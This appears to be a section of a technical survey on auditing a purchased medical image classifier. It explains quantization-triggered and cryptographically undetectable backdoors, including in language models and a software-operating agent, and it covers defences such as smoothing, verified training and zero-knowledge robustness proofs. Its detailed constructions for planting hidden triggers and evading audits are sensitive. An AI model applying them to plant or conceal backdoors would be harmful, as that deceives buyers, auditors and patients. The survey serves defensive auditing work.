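A network with weights 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 1 answers B at $(1, 1)$ instead of A, but compresses to the same network. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, that models with the same quantized version can behave differently before quantization. A provider can therefore show the auditor a well-behaved original whose compressed version is harmful.

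Their experiments used models that translate military messages from English into Ukrainian. At 16 bits, they found no cases in which a model swapped friend and enemy. After quantization, the rate of such swaps reached 85%. The messages were computer-generated, which may have made the behaviour easier to plant. The effect also varied with the method of quantization, so testing one 4-bit version of a model does not show that another made by a different method is safe.

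*AGENTQ* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that can operate other software. On one request, the 4-bit version issued a harmful command in all ten runs, and the 16-bit version in none. The 4-bit version also issued the correct command every time, so it would have passed a test that checked only for that command.

Image classifiers have the same weakness. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes earlier work in which rounding the weights made a classifier give wrong answers that the attacker had chosen. Without an attacker, compression seems to do much less harm. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a study in which 4-bit language models remained largely trustworthy, but it warns that good scores on ordinary tasks can hide the remaining risks.

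### Naming and certifying the deployment environment

To fill the gap that the hospital's certificate leaves on hardware and number format, the provider should add the following:

- the final model file, after any compiling and quantization
- the exact processor and whether several users share it
- the versions of the compiler, libraries and drivers, with their settings
- the number format for the weights and for the sums
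- the batch size.

Whether users share a processor matters because Möller and colleagues found that one processor gave slightly different results for some models when they ran it in a mode that divides it among users. Listing the hardware and software takes almost no effort, although it limits the provider's freedom to move the model to cheaper machines. But the list cannot settle everything, because exchange formats such as ONNX leave out many details of how a program calculates, as Manino and colleagues point out. *TAO* (2025) mentions a tool, FPRev, that can work out the order of additions on a given system, which would fill one of these gaps.

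The auditor should then certify the final version of the model, not the original. This is fairly easy with randomized smoothing, because the auditor can count the votes by running the compiled and quantized program on the processor that the hospital will use. The certificate then covers the network's own rounding, though rounding in the noise leaves a small gap. This takes the same amount of computation as before, but the auditor needs access to the right machine. A mathematical proof requires a verifier that models the deployed arithmetic, and none is available for most large networks. The hospital then has a proof about the network in exact arithmetic and has to rely on tests for how the deployed version differs from it.

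### Comparing outputs across machines

The simplest test is to run the same 300 fresh images on the auditor's machine and the deployment machine, in single and double precision, and compare the results. The computing takes minutes at most. The auditor should compare the scores for each class as well as the final answers, because a difference in scores changes the answer only when it is large enough to erase the top class's lead. Murray's altered networks would probably stand out on almost any image, since their rounding errors were about a million times larger than normal.

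The auditor has to allow for some difference, because machines that run the same model correctly seldom produce results that match to the last digit. *TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based partly on rounding theory and partly on measurements. A single generous tolerance for the final scores would be easier to apply but would give a dishonest provider more room to cheat.

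By the earlier rule of thumb, if all 300 images get matching classes, the share of images that would get different classes is below about 1%. This does not rule out a backdoor triggered by one particular image or a pattern in the corner. The comparison can also miss a model that misbehaves only on a type of machine the auditor did not try, so the auditor has to include the deployment machine in the comparison.

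### Fixed-point and deterministic execution

One way the provider can remove the uncertainty about the arithmetic is to use fixed-point execution, in which the machine stores every number as a whole number of small steps. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the available bits, which it usually does. The product of two signed 8-bit numbers is at most about 16,000, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of more than 130,000 such products. Each unit in the first layer adds only 3,072.

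The cost is that converting a model to fixed-point arithmetic is itself a form of quantization. It may reduce accuracy, and the auditor has to certify the converted model from scratch. The program also has to round in a specified way whenever it scales numbers between layers. (Zero-knowledge proofs usually need a similar conversion.)

Deterministic execution keeps ordinary floating-point numbers but fixes the order of every calculation, so the same input always gives the same output. *TAO* notes that existing systems that do this are slower and take considerable engineering work. Fixing the order makes disputes easier to settle and gives a verifier a definite order to model. It does not make the model safe, because a backdoor that depends on that order will work every time.

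### Rechecking after a change

A new processor, compiler version or number format can invalidate the earlier results, so each requires another check. For a routine software update, the auditor can first compare the model's scores on the same images before and after, and repeat the certification if the scores differ by more than the agreed tolerance. A new number format always requires a new certificate. This takes another 50-minute run with smoothing and may take much longer with a proof.

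The contract should require the provider to announce such changes in advance. If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, it can also delay an update until the auditor has finished. If the provider hosts the model, it can change the compiler without telling anyone, and the hospital may never find out unless the scores shift noticeably.

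## Hidden backdoors that testing and inspection cannot find

A model can give the same answers on every machine and still contain a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under widely trusted cryptographic assumptions, a provider can plant a backdoor that no practical test will reveal. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on its own records, but the company may have kept a secret key that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

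### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two ways of producing a model. An honest training procedure returns a classifier $h$. A dishonest procedure returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key, and anyone with the key can move an input a short distance to a new input that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell which procedure a classifier came from. For every efficient test $A$, which returns 1 for "backdoor" and 0 for "clean",

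$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

The security parameter $n$ works like the length of an encryption key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of $n$. When $n$ is large enough, detecting the backdoor is infeasible in practice, though an auditor with unlimited time could do it.

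Black-box undetectability covers tests that only send inputs and read the answers, which is usually all an auditor of a hosted model can do. White-box undetectability also covers tests that read every weight. In both cases, a backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because an efficient test can measure accuracy.

### A backdoor that opens with a signature

The black-box version relies on digital signatures, which use a private key to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

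The provider adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier $h$. The altered classifier treats each input as three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ for the desired answer, and a possible signature $s$. It then returns

$$\tilde h(w, y, s) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer that } y \text{ asks for} & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y),\\ h(w, y, s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

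An auditor who queries this model would have to forge a signature to see it behave differently from $h$. Seeing some altered inputs does not help, because each signature fits only the content it was made for. Even an auditor with the weights cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. But that auditor can see that the network contains a signature check, which an image classifier does not need, so inspection exposes this version.

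The change to the input can be tiny. Signatures of 512 bits are common. A provider could store one bit in each of 512 pixel values of a hospital image by changing each value by at most one step out of 255. A pathologist would not notice this change, whose $\ell_2$ norm would be at most $\sqrt{512}/255$, or about 0.09.

The construction works if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

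### Backdoors hidden in random weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that are white-box undetectable. These are for networks with one hidden layer, in which the provider draws the hidden weights at random and trains only the output layer. In one such design, called random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes

$$\cos\big(2\pi(g \cdot x + b)\big),$$

where $g$ is a list of random Gaussian weights and $b$ is a random shift. The classifier adds up the units with trained output weights, and the sign of the total determines the answer.

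A dishonest provider picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the hidden weights so that $g \cdot k$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by full turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, a unit at $\cos(2\pi \times 0.1) = 0.81$ with $g \cdot k = 3.5$ moves to $\cos(2\pi \times 3.6) = -0.81$. The weighted sum of the units therefore reverses too, whatever the output weights are, so training the output layer with a method designed for robustness does not help.

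To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to notice that the weights line up along some unknown direction. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently, and use them as the basis for encryption designed to withstand quantum attacks.

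In another version, which uses ReLU units, the provider makes the random weights vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs. This version relies on the assumption that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a large random graph.

In both designs, the provider can use the agreed data and follow the agreed training procedure exactly, tampering only with the random numbers. But the key is easy to steal. In the cosine version, anyone who obtains one image before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get $k$, then use it on any other image.

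### What this means for robustness claims

Suppose a training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. A provider that could plant an undetectable backdoor for that method could deliver a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input but still passes every efficient test an honest one would pass. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. An attack report, an inspection of the weights or the provider's statement that it used a respected robust training method would then be poor evidence of robustness.

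A sound proof, by contrast, covers every input within the radius, so the verifier does not need to find the trigger. A sound proof at radius 0.5 rules out the 0.09 change above as a trigger at that image, provided the proof also holds for the deployed machine's arithmetic.

Undetectable backdoors can keep honest providers from getting certificates. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored model at a radius large enough to contain the trigger, even if the backdoor is undetectable. If the verifier were also fast and regularly certified honest models at that radius, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor. No such test exists if the backdoor is white-box undetectable, so a sound verifier would have to return "unknown" or run out of time on nearly all honest models trained with the same method.

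In the signature version, a complete verifier would have to find a valid signature to refute the robustness claim. This is infeasible without the private key, so the verifier would almost certainly reach its time limit. The hospital cannot infer a backdoor from a timeout, because verifiers also run out of time on networks without backdoors.

The cosine version is weaker evidence that a fragile model can pass as a robust one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than those the backdoor provides. Any such search must also work on honest networks of this type, because otherwise it would reveal which networks have the backdoor. The honest networks are therefore not robust either.

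### Images without a proof

Proving that a model is robust on a sample of images gives weaker evidence about its robustness on other images. A backdoor that works within the radius on every image would fail an audit of 300 fresh images with a sound verifier, but one that works on only 1 image in 200 would pass about 22% of the time.

The hospital's provider claims only 94%, so about 6% of images would have no certificate even if the claim is true. Any of those images could have a trigger within the radius. An average also offers little protection against somebody who wants to change one patient's result, because only that patient's image needs to be vulnerable.

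The hospital can close this gap by certifying each image when it arrives and sending the uncertified ones to a pathologist. An attacker who alters an image by less than the certified radius then can't change its classification without the image going to a pathologist. The machine from the earlier example processes 10,000 small images per second, so a smoothing certificate with 100,000 noisy copies would take about 10 seconds per image. That may be acceptable for slides but not for video.

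### Triggers outside the radius

A trigger does not have to be small. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the early demonstration that made the problem widely known, used no cryptography. It considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate on images the trainer has not seen. The researchers added images containing a trigger, with wrong labels, to the training data for a classifier of US traffic signs. The trained network reliably recognised a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, and then read the stop sign as a speed limit sign. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%, so the customer's test would not have exposed the backdoor.

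In an image the size of the hospital's, a note covering 4 by 4 pixels changes 48 numbers. If each changes by 0.5, the $\ell_2$ norm of the change is about 3.5, seven times the certified radius. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate for changes of up to 8 steps does not cover the note either, because each number changes by about 128 steps.

Asking for a larger radius would not solve the problem. A small group of abnormal cells might also change 48 numbers by 0.5, which would give it the same norm as the sticker. A model that is robust to every change of this size would have to ignore the abnormal cells as well as the sticker.

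Some triggers require no change to the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe "semantic" backdoors, whose trigger is a feature that some ordinary inputs already have, such as a car in a rare colour. In one of their examples, a model classifies every review that mentions a certain name as positive. For the hospital, the trigger might be an unusual stain used by one laboratory. Even a certificate that covered the stained image would not help, because it would only show that the wrong answer is stable.

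Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that inputs with the trigger must be a small part of the whole, because the model cannot give both the correct answer and the attacker's answer to them. A common trigger would noticeably lower accuracy, so the attacker needs a rare one, which a random sample will probably miss. The auditor can deliberately include pen marks, labels, dust and unusual stains in the test, but this finds only triggers that somebody has thought of.

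### How close the theory is to real networks

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for networks much simpler than those in commercial use. Researchers have since tried to extend the result in several directions.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a much wider range of networks. It assumes a powerful cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient method can tell apart two that behave the same. The backdoor is white-box undetectable only when compared with honest models scrambled in the same way. Bogdanov and colleagues consider the method far from practical. A buyer can also refuse an obfuscated model, since ordinary training does not produce one.

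Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a backdoor can be hidden in a deep network if the first layer is random, stays fixed during training and compresses the input, and the later layers don't compress it further. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power can detect the backdoor only slightly better than by guessing, and this advantage shrinks as the compression increases.

The backdoor also works the opposite way from an adversarial example. Someone with the key can change an input substantially while barely changing the network's output, so the model fails to distinguish inputs that it should. A local robustness certificate cannot reveal this, because it only guarantees that the answer stays the same.

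Bogdanov and colleagues' experiments are small. One network compressed clothing images from 784 numbers to 256. The auditor's possible advantage is roughly $\sqrt{256/784}$, or 0.57, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the theorem guarantees very little secrecy at this size. In another test, on a single layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted change moved the output by only $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best of three search methods found a change that moved it by 0.03. The researchers acknowledge that such a strong backdoor may no longer be hidden from unlimited computing power, but they think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss it.

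In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two standard image classifiers, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, and tested them on photographs and biomedical images. These widely used designs come closest to what a hospital might buy. Any network that separates two classes must represent the difference between them somewhere, and the attack amplifies this existing difference instead of adding something new. The final model differs from the original only in the weights of its last layer.

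They report high success rates and almost no loss of accuracy. They tried five known defences, including removing little-used weights and searching for the trigger, and none disabled the backdoor without making the model useless. But they only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable, and their results on these five defences are weaker evidence about tests that nobody has tried yet.

Eggen and colleagues also examine a preprint by Choudhary et al. that claims a proof for pre-trained image classifiers. They object that the proof compares the backdoored model to the honest model with random noise added to its weights. An auditor who expects a model without that noise could notice the difference.

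Eggen and colleagues describe a language model backdoor by Draguns et al. that no efficient search can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights. This is weaker than full white-box undetectability, because an auditor may still be able to tell that something is there. Neither this work nor the obfuscation result proves that someone can completely hide a backdoor in a language model trained in the usual way. That gives buyers little reassurance, because a backdoor can escape the tests an auditor actually runs even if nobody has proved that it escapes every possible test.

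### Verified training with outside randomness

A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor after training can try to prevent it during training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the provider prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed training procedure. Since their backdoors can be planted by altering only the random numbers used in training, the proof must cover those numbers too. The buyer could supply them, or the provider could prove that it drew them properly. Several servers could also generate them jointly, which keeps them random as long as at least one server is honest.

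This would stop the cosine and ReLU backdoors, as well as Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, which differs from honest training only in how the provider draws the first layer. It would expose the changes that Eggen and colleagues make after training, because the final weights would no longer match the procedure. It would not stop a BadNets-style backdoor if the provider supplies the training data, since the provider can follow the procedure exactly on mislabelled images.

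Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than training the model. The more serious difficulty is that the buyer has to specify the training procedure and provide trustworthy data. The hospital has slides, but it is paying a provider because it doesn't know how to train a good model. Goldwasser and colleagues say that the problem is much harder in this case and leave it open.

### Retraining the model

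A buyer with the weights could train the model a little further on clean data to try to disable the backdoor. A few steps of this training were enough against the processor-triggered backdoors of Möller and colleagues. But after Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can make a network completely resistant to the usual kind of retraining. The provider runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, so the vote stays the same. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change to it affects the result. Here that effect is zero, so training leaves every weight unchanged. An attentive buyer would notice that training changes nothing, and anyone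 reading the weights would see the three copies.

The signature backdoor often survives retraining even without this trick. Ordinary images never contain a valid signature, so the signature check doesn't affect the model's answers during retraining, and the training tends to leave it unchanged. It is not known whether the cosine and ReLU backdoors can be made to survive.

### Smoothing the inputs

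Adding noise to the input can destroy a delicate trigger. At a noise level of 0.25, a typical pixel value moves by about 64 steps out of 255, so a signature stored in single steps would not survive. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a version of smoothing for models that return a score between $-1$ and $1$. They average the scores over many noisy copies and prove that the averaged score $\bar h$ satisfies

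$$|\bar h(x) - \bar h(x')| \le \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma}\,\lVert x - x' \rVert_2.$$

This bound holds for any network, including one that a dishonest provider designed, but it is loose. With $\sigma = 0.25$, it allows the signature's change of 0.09 to move the score by almost 1.4. The vote-based certificate from Cohen and colleagues gives the hospital a stronger guarantee. If the noise is genuine, no trigger within the certified radius of 0.5 can change the smoothed answer, even if the base network contains a backdoor.

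Smoothing may also make the model less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the data, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{d}$ to the average error, where $d$ is the number of values in the input and $L$ is the most that the true answer changes per unit of distance. For the hospital's images at $\sigma = 0.25$, this bound is about $28L$. To guarantee an added error below 0.1, $L$ would have to be below about 0.0036. The true answers could then differ by only 0.2 on a scale from $-1$ to $1$, even between an all-black and an all-white image, which are about 55 apart. The true answers for healthy and cancerous tissue are very different, so the theorem gives the hospital no useful guarantee of accuracy. The hospital can instead measure the smoothed model's accuracy on its own slides.

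A provider that knows the noise level can also prepare for it by using a trigger much larger than the noise, such as a sticker, or by storing a signature with enough repetition to survive. More noise would defeat a stronger trigger but eventually make the model useless on clean images.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to reduce or remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. The method builds on random self-reducibility, the idea that one can work out the answer to a specific question from the answers to random ones.

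A textbook example is a linear function $f$, for which

$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

for every $r$. Suppose a model of $f$ is correct on 99% of random inputs but has a backdoor at $x$. The user picks $r$ at random, asks the model about $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts. Each question looks random on its own, so the trigger in $x$ has no special effect. The result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even though a direct question about $x$ would always get the wrong answer.

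The method depends on a known structure in the true answers, which the provider cannot influence. This is also its main limitation. A diagnosis is not a linear function of pixel values, so the hospital would need to know some other rule that connects the correct answers for different slides. With such a rule, a buyer could use the method even if the provider keeps the model's weights secret, because it needs only the model's answers.

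## Proving robustness when the model's weights are secret

A verifier such as CROWN has to read every weight in the network, and many providers will not share the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can run the verifier on its own machine and prove to the buyer that the run was correct without revealing them.

### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

The proof concerns a public claim, such as "the model behind this commitment is locally robust at this image out to this radius". The provider holds secret data that support the claim, called the witness, which here consists of the weights and all the intermediate results of the verifier's run. The provider uses the claim and the witness to compute a proof, which is an ordinary file. The hospital runs a checking program on the claim and the file, and the program accepts or rejects.

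*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists three properties that such a system must have. It is complete if an honest provider can always get a true claim accepted. It is sound if a dishonest provider has a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. It is zero-knowledge if the hospital learns nothing except that the claim is true, even if it breaks the protocol's rules to find out more.

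A sound proof system guarantees that the provider carried out the stated calculation on the committed weights, but not that the calculation is a sound robustness verifier. An unsound verifier can return "true" for a fragile model, and the provider can then correctly prove that it did.

A buyer can check arithmetic on numbers that the provider keeps secret. Suppose the provider claims that one secret matrix is the product of two others. The provider encodes each matrix as a polynomial and commits to it. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so if the claim is false, the two sides of the equation will almost certainly differ at a randomly chosen point. The provider therefore only has to show that the equation holds at that point, and it masks the values so that they reveal nothing about the matrices.

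### How CROWN bounds the margin

Interval arithmetic fails on the earlier example with the margin

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x + 0.1$$

for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. It gives a lower bound of $-0.9$, although the margin never falls below 0.1. Instead of splitting the problem into cases, CROWN replaces the ReLU with straight lines.

On this interval, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is never below the line $x$ and never above the line $0.5x + 0.5$. The margin adds the ReLU, so a lower bound on the margin needs the lower line:

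$$m(x) \ge x - x + 0.1 = 0.1.$$

The two $x$ terms cancel because CROWN treats them as the same variable. If the margin subtracted the ReLU instead, CROWN would use the upper line.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the margin at the output and works backwards. It replaces each unit's activation function (the ReLU or a similar function) with one of its lines, substitutes the formula for the layer before, and repeats this until only the input $x$ is left. The result is a bound of the form $a \cdot x + d$. For changes of up to $\varepsilon$ to every number in the input, the worst case is easy to calculate:

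$$m(x) \ge a \cdot x_0 + d - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|.$$

The right lines for a unit depend on the range of values it can receive, so CROWN first has to run the same backward procedure for every earlier layer. For $m$ layers of $n$ units each, the running time grows in proportion to $m^2 n^3$, so doubling the width multiplies the running time by about eight.

The choice of lines can determine whether the bound gives a certificate. The constant 0 is also never above the ReLU, but using it as the lower line in the example gives $-x + 0.1$, which can be as low as $-0.9$. This bound is true but too low to give a certificate, unlike the bound from the earlier line.

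### PANDA step by step

Zhong and colleagues use this in PANDA, their system for proving local robustness in zero knowledge. A provider that picks a poor but valid line only weakens its own bound, so the hospital needs to know only that each line is valid, not how the provider chose it. The hospital's procedure would be as follows.

1. The provider and the hospital agree on the public claim, which consists of the image, the radius, the network's architecture and the classes to compare. The provider must have committed to the weights before it sees the image.
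2. The provider runs CROWN on its own machine, outside the proof, and records every intermediate result, including the lines it chose.
3. The provider commits to this record.
4. The provider proves that the record is consistent. Every matrix calculation must be correct, every line must be a valid bound, and the final bound must satisfy the claim.
5. The hospital works out from the public architecture which checks the proof has to contain. It rejects the proof if any are missing or fail.

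Proof systems of this kind calculate with whole numbers, so the provider first multiplies every weight by a large factor and rounds the result. Most of the tests used 14 bits per number. The numbers grow with every multiplication, so the provider must also divide and round along the way and prove that it did so correctly. For example, to show that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3, it supplies the remainder 2 and proves that $17 = 5 \times 3 + 2$ and that the remainder is at least 0 and less than 5.

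### The four-point test

A line that bounds an activation function must do so at every point of an interval, and nobody can check infinitely many points. For ReLU, the bounds are easy to prove because the function consists of two straight pieces. The provider proves that the upper line meets the function at both ends of the interval and that the lower line passes through zero with a slope of 0 or 1.

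Many networks use smooth, S-shaped functions such as tanh instead. The gap between a line and such a curve is smallest either at an end of the interval or where the line and the curve have the same slope. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, one on each side of zero, so it is enough to check four points: these two and the two ends of the interval.

Suppose the provider claims that the line $0.75z + 0.05$ lies above tanh between $-1$ and $1$. At $-1$ the line is at $-0.70$ and the curve at $-0.76$, and at $1$ they are at $0.80$ and $0.76$, so a test of only the two ends would accept the line. But tanh has the same slope as the line, $0.75$, at about $-0.55$ and $0.55$. At $0.55$ the line is at $0.46$ and the curve is at $0.50$, so the line is not a valid upper bound. Raising it to $0.75z + 0.1$ puts it above the curve at all four points.

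Secrecy causes a complication. A point of equal slope only matters if it lies inside the interval, but saying whether it does would reveal something about the interval, which depends on the secret weights. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by combining the cases. For an upper line $h$, an activation function $\sigma$, an interval ending at $u$, and a point of equal slope $z_2$ on the right, the provider proves that

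$$(u - z_2)\,\big(h(z_2) - \sigma(z_2)\big) \ge 0.$$

If $z_2$ is below $u$, the line must be on or above the curve at $z_2$. If $z_2$ is beyond $u$, the line can be below the curve, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The hospital sees the same inequality in both cases. The combined test rejects some valid lines, but Zhong and colleagues prove that it accepts every line that CROWN would choose.

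### The cost of 300 proofs

The largest ReLU network tested classified handwritten digits and had four layers, 1,024 units in each hidden layer, and 2.9 million parameters. For one image, proving took about 226 seconds on one processor core, checking took 9.6 seconds, and the proof was 17 MB. CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds, so keeping the weights secret made the provider's work take about 500 times as long. A tanh network of the same size took 334 seconds to prove and 14 seconds to check.

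At the ReLU rates, 300 images would require

$$300 \times 226 \text{ s} \approx 19 \text{ hours}$$

of proving on one core, 48 minutes of checking and about 5 GB of proofs. The provider can prove many images at once on separate cores, although Zhong and colleagues allowed each job up to 72 GiB of memory. For a network of this size, a provider could hardly refuse because of the cost.

If the hospital's provider can certify only 94% of images, it cannot produce proofs for about 18 of the 300. The auditor counts every image without a proof as a failure, so the provider gains nothing by omitting them.

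The public claim compares the model's class with one rival class at a time, so a ten-class model needs nine comparisons. One proof can cover all nine, but the hospital has to check that none is missing. The claim also allows ties, because it only requires the rival's score to be no higher. A useless network that gave every class the same score would therefore pass for any label. The hospital can prevent this by requiring the rival's score to be lower by some small amount.

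### The rounding gap

A PANDA proof applies to the network with rounded numbers, but the hospital may be using the original floating-point version. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers also lose precision because they represent real numbers in fixed-point form.

Zhong and colleagues measured the effect of rounding but did not prove a limit on it. On the largest ReLU network, the final bounds differed from those of ordinary CROWN by about 0.01%. The difference was 6.3% on the tanh network and 12.6% on a tiny network with 8 bits per number. PANDA certified every image that CROWN certified.

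For that last result, Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA only on images that CROWN had already certified. The test therefore shows that rounding seldom makes an honest provider lose a certificate, but not how often PANDA would certify an image that CROWN rejects, which is the error a dishonest provider would want. Murray's altered networks, with rounding errors magnified about a millionfold, show that a provider can build a model for which small errors matter.

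Serving the rounded model in fixed-point arithmetic would narrow the gap but not close it. The proof and the service would then use the same weights, but Zhong and colleagues state that they have not shown that an accepted proof guarantees robustness even for the rounded network, because CROWN's own steps are rounded too.

Azkaban, which Das, Ng and colleagues published in 2026, is designed to close this gap. According to Zhong and colleagues, it uses a different method of tracing bounds through the network and adds an interval analysis of the fixed-point arithmetic, so that rounding provably cannot turn a false claim into a proven one. They report that PANDA is faster and has much smaller proofs. PANDA's speed may matter more with an honest provider, but the hospital is worried about a dishonest one, so Azkaban's guarantee is more useful to it. That guarantee still applies only to the arithmetic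 in the proof, so the hospital would also have to check that the deployed model uses the same arithmetic.

### Other limits of PANDA

The version of PANDA that Zhong and colleagues tested does not keep the weights secret. To simplify the programming, they used cryptographic components without the zero-knowledge property, and they warn against using the code to protect a confidential model. They estimate that zero-knowledge components would multiply the proving time by a small constant. A provider could reasonably decline to use PANDA until somebody has built and tested a version with them.

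PANDA also reveals the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of units in each, though the provider can disguise the exact sizes by adding dummy layers and weights. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a way to hide the architecture completely with little overhead, but for proofs about neural networks in general, not for PANDA. If the architecture is hidden, the hospital can't check it for unusual structures, such as three copies of the same network, which can be a sign of tampering.

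PANDA is a poor fit for the hospital's certificate. Its claims use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a proof could confirm only a small part of the hospital's $\ell_2$ claim. All the tested networks were also fully connected, while most image classifiers have other kinds of layers.

If the provider used randomized smoothing, a zero-knowledge proof would have to cover every run of the base network. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a single run can take minutes to hours, even for small models. At one minute per run, proving the runs on 100,000 noisy copies of one image would take 69 days on one machine. The auditor can instead send the noisy copies to the provider's server and count the votes, but then needs assurance that the answers came from the committed model.

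### FairProof and certificates for each customer

Yadav and colleagues designed FairProof for a customer who receives a decision, for example on a loan, from a model whose weights are secret. With the decision, the customer gets a certificate for their own data. The certificate states how far their non-sensitive details could change without the decision changing or coming to depend on a sensitive feature such as race.

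This can be reduced to local robustness. The provider sets the sensitive feature to each possible value in turn, finds the radius within which the decision stays the same, and reports the smallest one. A ReLU network divides the input space into flat-sided regions and is linear within each one, so the provider can find each radius by searching region by region. The search starts in the region that contains the customer's data and moves outwards, always crossing the nearest boundary next, until it reaches a boundary where the decision changes.

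The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, so FairProof only works for tiny networks. On a standard set of German credit records, a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and was 43.5 KB. Zhong and colleagues, who developed PANDA, compared it with FairProof, part of which they had to rewrite because its developers had not released it. On a network with ten hidden units, FairProof took 66 seconds and PANDA 35, but FairProof's proof was about 200 times smaller and took 0.02 seconds to check. On the smallest digit classifier, PANDA took 23 seconds per proof, while FairProof did not finish any of the five proofs attempted. Four ran for more than an hour, and one needed more than 512 GiB of memory.

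When a certificate is made at the customer's own input, the provider has no known audit set to prepare for. But Luck and colleagues point out that such certificates give no guarantee before the model is in use, so they cannot help the hospital decide whether to buy it. The hospital could also use PANDA this way, on each slide as it arrives. Four minutes per image might be fast enough for a pathology laboratory, but the proof would also have to cover the answer that the hospital received.

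### SecureCROWN and the assumption of honest conduct

In both PANDA and FairProof, the provider sees the test image. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureCROWN, which hides the image from the provider and the weights from the hospital. Only the hospital learns the lower bound on the margin. An auditor could therefore reuse the same images without showing them to the provider.

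The method splits every secret number into two random-looking shares, one for each party. To share the number 7, for example, a party could keep 52 and send 55, because they add up to 107 and only the last two digits count. Neither party can work out anything about the number from its own share alone. Each party can add shared numbers by itself, but to multiply them, the parties must exchange messages and use random numbers that a trusted third party prepared beforehand. The two parties run the whole CROWN calculation on shares and combine them only at the end.

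SecureCROWN returned the same verdict as ordinary CROWN on every image tested, across eight networks. Checking the largest network, which has ten layers of 200 units, took 151 to 200 seconds per image, depending on the connection. The parties had to exchange 604 MB per image, or about 180 GB for 300 images. The preparation produced another 31 GB of random material, and each new image needs fresh material.

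The security proof assumes that both parties are semi-honest, meaning that they follow the protocol but may try to learn more than they should from the messages they receive. This assumption is reasonable for two hospitals comparing records, but not for a provider that may be cheating. At the end of the calculation, the provider sends its share of the bound, and the hospital adds it to its own. Suppose the true bound is $-3$, which means there is no certificate. If the provider adds 5 to its share before sending it, the hospital gets 2 and concludes that the model is robust.

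Song and colleagues outline how to upgrade the protocol to handle a party that breaks the rules. Even then, the hospital would need a commitment, because a provider could follow every step correctly but use a different model's weights. Zhong and colleagues add that nobody else can check the result afterwards. A regulator can run the checking program on a PANDA proof years later, but SecureCROWN doesn't produce a proof that can be checked this way.

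### Errors in proof circuits

Someone must first translate the claim that the provider ran CROWN correctly into a long list of equations, called a circuit or constraint system. The zero-knowledge system checks only these equations. If one is missing, a provider can satisfy the others with false numbers and get a valid proof of a false claim.

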